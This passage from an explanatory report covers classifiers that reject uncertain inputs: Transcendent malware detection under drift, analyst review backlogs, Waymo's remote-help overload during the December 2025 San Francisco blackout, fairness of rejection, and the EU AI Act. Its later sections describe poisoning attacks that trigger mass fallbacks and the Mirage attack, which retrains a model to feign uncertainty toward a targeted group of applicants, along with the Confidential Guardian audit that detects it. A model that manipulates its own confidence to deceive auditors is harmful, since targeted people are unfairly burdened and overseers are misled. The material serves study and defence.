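Barbero and colleagues built Transcendent, a system that quarantines apps its classifier probably can't judge. The apps stay in quarantine until an analyst has examined them. The researchers trained the classifier on Android apps from 2014, using features such as the permissions an app requests. The classifier labels each new app malicious or harmless. Transcendent then computes a conformal p-value, as Deep k-Nearest Neighbors does, but from the app's distance to the classifier's decision boundary. A small value means that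 the app fits its label unusually badly, and Transcendent quarantines the app if the value is below the threshold for that label. The researchers chose the pair of thresholds that gave the best accepted predictions on the 2014 apps while rejecting fewer than 15% of them.

They then tested the system on apps from the next four years without ever retraining it. They measured its performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of malware verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of malware the classifier catches):

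F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Accuracy would be misleading here because only about a tenth of the apps were malicious. A scanner that labeled every app harmless would be about 90% accurate but have an F1 of zero. The table gives the average monthly F1 over the 48 months for three ways of computing the p-values and for one method that uses the classifier's own probabilities.

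| Basis for rejection | Accepted apps | Rejected apps | All apps, no rejection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P-values from one held-out part of the training data | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| P-values from ten parts, pooled | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| P-values from ten models that vote | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Probabilities from ten models that vote | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.46 |

The classifiers became worse than random in under a year without rejection, but with it even the two weaker versions kept F1 above 0.8 for two years. Rejecting apps by probability hardly helped, because the rejected apps were nearly as easy to classify as the ones kept.

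An F1 of zero on rejected apps means the classifier would have missed every malicious app in quarantine. Barbero and colleagues conclude that it would have misclassified the harmless apps too, but F1 can't show this because it ignores harmless apps that a classifier correctly clears. Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day, and only about 14 malicious apps arrived each day, so at least 12 of those rejected were harmless, and the classifier may have been right about many of them.

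The rejection rate began near the 15% limit and rose slowly each year as new apps grew less like those of 2014. Rejections averaged 26 a day, nearly a fifth of the experiment's roughly 140 daily apps. By one estimate, an average company can label 80 samples a day, well above that number. But *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites an upper estimate of 10,000 apps submitted to the Google Play store each day, and the same rejection rate there would mean nearly 2,000 rejections a day.

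### Retraining on what analysts find

The usual remedy for drift is to have analysts label some new apps each month and retrain the model on them. Rejected apps are natural candidates for labeling, because the model learns most from apps it can't yet classify.

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested this on Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They compared 16 combinations of classifier and confidence score, including four versions of Transcendent. Each month they retrained the models with correct labels for 400 apps, mostly those the model was least sure of. Even so, F1 fell by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points a month for every combination, and averaged between 27% and 44% over 30 months.

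An analyst team that reviewed the 400 apps with the lowest confidence would have found, at best, 31% of a month's errors, compared with about 12% if it had picked 400 apps at random. Some confidence scores were least reliable at their highest values. One such score is higher the closer an app lies to the typical app of its class. Of the 1% of predictions with the highest scores, 16.8% were wrong, compared with about 8% of all predictions. This may be because some malware imitates ordinary apps well.

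Rejection also lowered F1 on the accepted apps for nine of the 16 combinations. Suppose 100 apps are malicious, and a scanner flags 100 apps and is right about 50 of them, which gives an F1 of 0.5. It then withholds 40 borderline flags, of which 25 were right. The remaining apps include 25 correct detections, 35 false alarms and 50 misses, so F1 falls to 0.37. The scanner is not necessarily less safe, because the 25 malicious apps it withheld are in quarantine. But Herzog and colleagues show that the effect on F1 depends heavily on the score used to reject apps. For the same predictions from the same classifier, one score raised F1 on accepted apps by 4 points and another lowered it by 13.

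The Transcendent versions gained the most, 6 to 7 points, but the best reached only 45% on accepted apps, compared with 95% in the original experiment. Part of the difference is because Herzog and colleagues set the thresholds without using labels. The newer apps also seem much harder. On the apps from the original experiment, the best combination averaged an F1 of 83% with only 50 new labels a month, so tests on older collections probably make both rejection and retraining look better than they are today.

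McFadden and colleagues tried to make rejection part of what the model learns. Their system receives a reward for each correct verdict and a penalty for each wrong one. If it rejects an app it would have classified correctly, the penalty is ten times the reward it gave up. If it rejects one it would have misclassified, the reward is a tenth of the penalty it avoided. Every rejection also carries a fixed penalty. When the system could reject apps, its F1 over time was on average 14 points higher than that of the best standard classifier, though the gain varied widely between tests. In the comparison by Herzog and colleagues, it had the highest F1 before rejection, at 43.5%, but rejection added only 0.1 points.

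All of these schemes are limited by the supply of labels. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) explains that to label a program, an expert has to take it apart by hand or run a slow analysis of its behaviour in an isolated environment, and that neither scales. Users stay exposed while they wait for labels. *ADAPT* (2025) instead trains the model on its own confident predictions. This saves labour, but it is close to the opposite of a fail-safe default, since a confident error becomes a training example. Barbero and colleagues tested an earlier system of this kind, DroidEvolver, which held steady for about 20 months and then deteriorated as it learned from its own mistakes. Another way to save labour, which *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) examines, is to retrain only when a separate check detects drift.

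### When the queue overflows

Suppose that a security company scans 100,000 files a day, rejects 2% of them, and needs five minutes to review each rejected file, which is optimistic for malware. The daily work comes to

100,000 × 0.02 × 5 / 60 ≈ 167 hours

or 21 analysts who each review files for eight hours. If a distribution shift raises the rejection rate to 20%, the company needs 1,667 hours a day and 208 analysts.

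It won't have another 187 analysts available. The original 21 can review 2,000 files a day while 20,000 arrive, so the backlog grows by 18,000 a day. After five days it reaches 90,000, and a file added to the end of the queue waits 45 days. When the rejection rate returns to 2%, the analysts can only keep up with new arrivals, so the backlog stays at 90,000. With a fifth more capacity, they would clear it in 225 days.

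The company could loosen the threshold, but it would then accept more of the files that its model classifies least reliably, just when the model is least reliable overall. A fixed quota of rejections has the same effect automatically. Leaving the files in quarantine keeps malware out but blocks honest users for weeks, and they will usually be most of the people affected because malicious files are rare. Reviewers could spend one minute on each file instead of five, but this would raise F in the formula for overall error.

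Past workload is also a poor guide to future workload. Every month, Herzog and colleagues reset each threshold to the value that would have rejected 400 apps a month over the previous six months. During the test, 400 apps was about 12% of monthly arrivals. One score rejected 23.6% of apps on average, about twice the target, while most of the others rejected slightly too few.

### The traffic lights of San Francisco

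Planning for average demand works when requests for help are independent. Suppose 800 driverless cars each need one minute of help from a remote worker every hour. On average, about 13 requests are open at a time, and the number will rarely exceed 25 by chance. If a single event makes every car need a minute of help every five minutes, the average rises to 160.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car could also ask remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explains that these requests spiked and created a backlog, and that slow replies added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed.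 The requests were a precaution, but some cars waited in the middle of intersections.

Waymo emphasised that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but in this account it did not say how often they had stalled. It later gave figures to the state regulator, and SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) quotes them. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars in the outage area stalled for more than two minutes a total of 1,593 times. That is nearly two stalls per car. If the cars crossed about 7,000 signals, it is also more than one stall for every five crossings, though some stalls may not have been at signals. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on, so someone may have had to move the car in up to 64 cases.

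The company also wrote that pausing its service and parking the cars had kept them from obstructing emergency vehicles at the peak of the recovery effort, but city records seem to contradict this. Waymo suspended service at 5:55 p.m., and the city received the most reports of driverless cars causing trouble between 6 and 8 p.m. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building.

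SFMTA was arguing for stricter rules at the time, and it acknowledges that it can't always separate the cars' effects from the outage's in its records. But both sides agree about the cause. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Chinmay Jain, a Waymo director, told city supervisors the cars had managed well early in the blackout, but requests for remote checks had built up as it continued into the evening.

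The same overload also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services, which was the city's backup for dealing with stuck cars. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on it, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo attributed the slow answers to the surge in requests from its cars.

Jain told supervisors that Waymo has since found a way to notify its whole fleet of an outage, so that cars need not ask for help at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This fits the logic of a fail-safe default, because a confirmed outage gives the car a positive reason to treat the signal as a four-way stop. But the fix covers only outages, and the cars still depend on remote staff for other problems that affect many of them at once. Philip Koopman,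 who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that companies can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could fill the streets with things the cars have never encountered and cut their connection to remote staff.

### Attackers who want to be rejected

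The overload of Waymo's staff was unintentional, but an attacker could overload a system deliberately. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 attack by Lorenz and colleagues on classifiers that hand doubtful inputs to a fallback. The attacker poisons the training data so that many later inputs trigger the fallback. The attack can succeed without causing any wrong predictions, because the extra fallbacks slow the service down or force it to pay for much more human work.

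A simpler version needs no access to the training data. An attacker who uploads 10,000 strange files to the security company in the example creates 833 hours of analyst work with almost no effort. They can also hide one piece of real malware among the files and wait for the company to loosen its threshold or hurry its reviews. A stricter threshold makes this attack easier, since more kinds of file will trigger a review.

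Operators can limit how many reviews each account can trigger, or give each large customer a separate queue so that one customer's rejections don't delay everyone else's. Both measures require operators to identify the sender. When they can't, an automatic first pass that sorts out duplicates and obvious junk helps, but a patient attacker can vary the files to get past it.

### Who gets rejected

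A low average rejection rate can hide a high rate for a small group. Suppose a lender's model rejects as unusual 5% of applicants from a group that makes up 90% of the total, and 25% of everyone else. The overall rate is 7%, which may look fine to the lender, but people in the smaller group are five times as likely to face extra paperwork and delay. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training data usually contains fewer examples of people from small groups, so the model classifies more of them as unusual.

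Jones and colleagues found in 2021 that rejecting uncertain predictions can raise average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between groups, and can even make accuracy worse for some of them. For example, suppose a model is right about 60 people in a group of 100, but is more confident in its 40 errors than in its right answers because it relies on a pattern that doesn't hold for this group. Rejecting the 40 least confident predictions removes 40 right answers. Only 20 of the remaining 60 predictions are right, so accuracy drops from 60% to 33%.

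Goldwasser and colleagues, who proved the guarantees for arbitrary test inputs, warn against using their own method in such cases. Their example is software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph and makes far more errors on dark-skinned faces, probably because the training data had too few of them. Rejecting those faces would reduce the errors but deny those people the service. The researchers recommend collecting more diverse training data or not using machine learning for the task.

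### Uncertainty on purpose

An institution can also deliberately make its model uncertain. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a lender that wants to avoid a certain group of applicants. Refusing them outright could attract regulators' attention, so the lender makes its model "uncertain" about them, which looks like caution. The applicants then face a long review with demanding requirements, and many give up.

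Their attack, Mirage, takes a finished classifier and trains it further. Outside the targeted group, training continues as usual. For people inside it, the training pushes the model's output towards a nearly even spread that slightly favours the correct answer. With C classes, the target probabilities are

ε + (1 − ε)/C for the correct class

(1 − ε)/C for each other class

The loan experiment had two classes, repaid and not repaid, and ε was 0.2, so the targets were 0.6 and 0.4. The group consisted of people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted to borrow for home improvements. After the attack, the model still classified 93.7% of them correctly, almost exactly as before, so an auditor who tests only accuracy will find nothing wrong. But its confidence was only around 60%. If the lender accepts only predictions with confidence above, say, 75%, nearly all of these applicants go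 to review.

The attack leaves a trace, because the model's confidence is now far below its accuracy. Confidential Guardian, the check that Rabanser and colleagues propose, sorts predictions on reference examples into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The model fails if the gap in any bin exceeds the auditor's limit. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighted by the number of examples in each bin.

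| Task | Targeted group | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | Gap in the targeted bin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan repayment | Young applicants with low scores, as above | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.114 |
| Income above $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.092 |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.329 |
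| Object in a photograph | Willow trees | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.585 |

The gap for loans is smaller than the difference between 94% and 60%, probably because the same bin also contains applicants for whom the model's uncertainty is justified.

A lender would not want to hand its model to the auditor, and might run the test on a cleaner model than the one it uses. Confidential Guardian therefore uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets one party prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender commits to one model and proves that this model produced the results, while keeping its parameters secret. For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per reference example, so an audit with 1,000 examples would take about seven minutes. For the much larger network that estimates age, it took 333 seconds and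 1.27 gigabytes per example, so the same number of examples would take almost four days and more than a terabyte.

The auditor also needs reference examples from the targeted group, without knowing which group that is. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of that group from the reference set, the attack became much harder to detect. Models are often miscalibrated by accident, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed test as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of bad intent. The check covers only the model's confidence. A lender whose model reports its confidence accurately could still make the review so unpleasant that people withdraw, which an auditor would find only by following what happens to rejected applicants.

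### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. The Act's preamble describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that lets a system safely interrupt its operation when it encounters certain anomalies or leaves predetermined limits.

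Because Article 15 says "may", developers must make their systems robust but don't have to do it by rejecting inputs. The article also requires, where appropriate, measures against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. It sets no limit on rejection rates and no minimum for review capacity, so a company could formally comply with a fail-safe plan that sends every doubtful case to human review, even if there are more cases than the reviewers can handle. A regulator might well decide that such a system isn't resilient, though.

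These requirements do not apply yet. Article 15 was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it shortly before then. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

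One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A company that follows the official standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how companies manage quality, and were still working on the rest.
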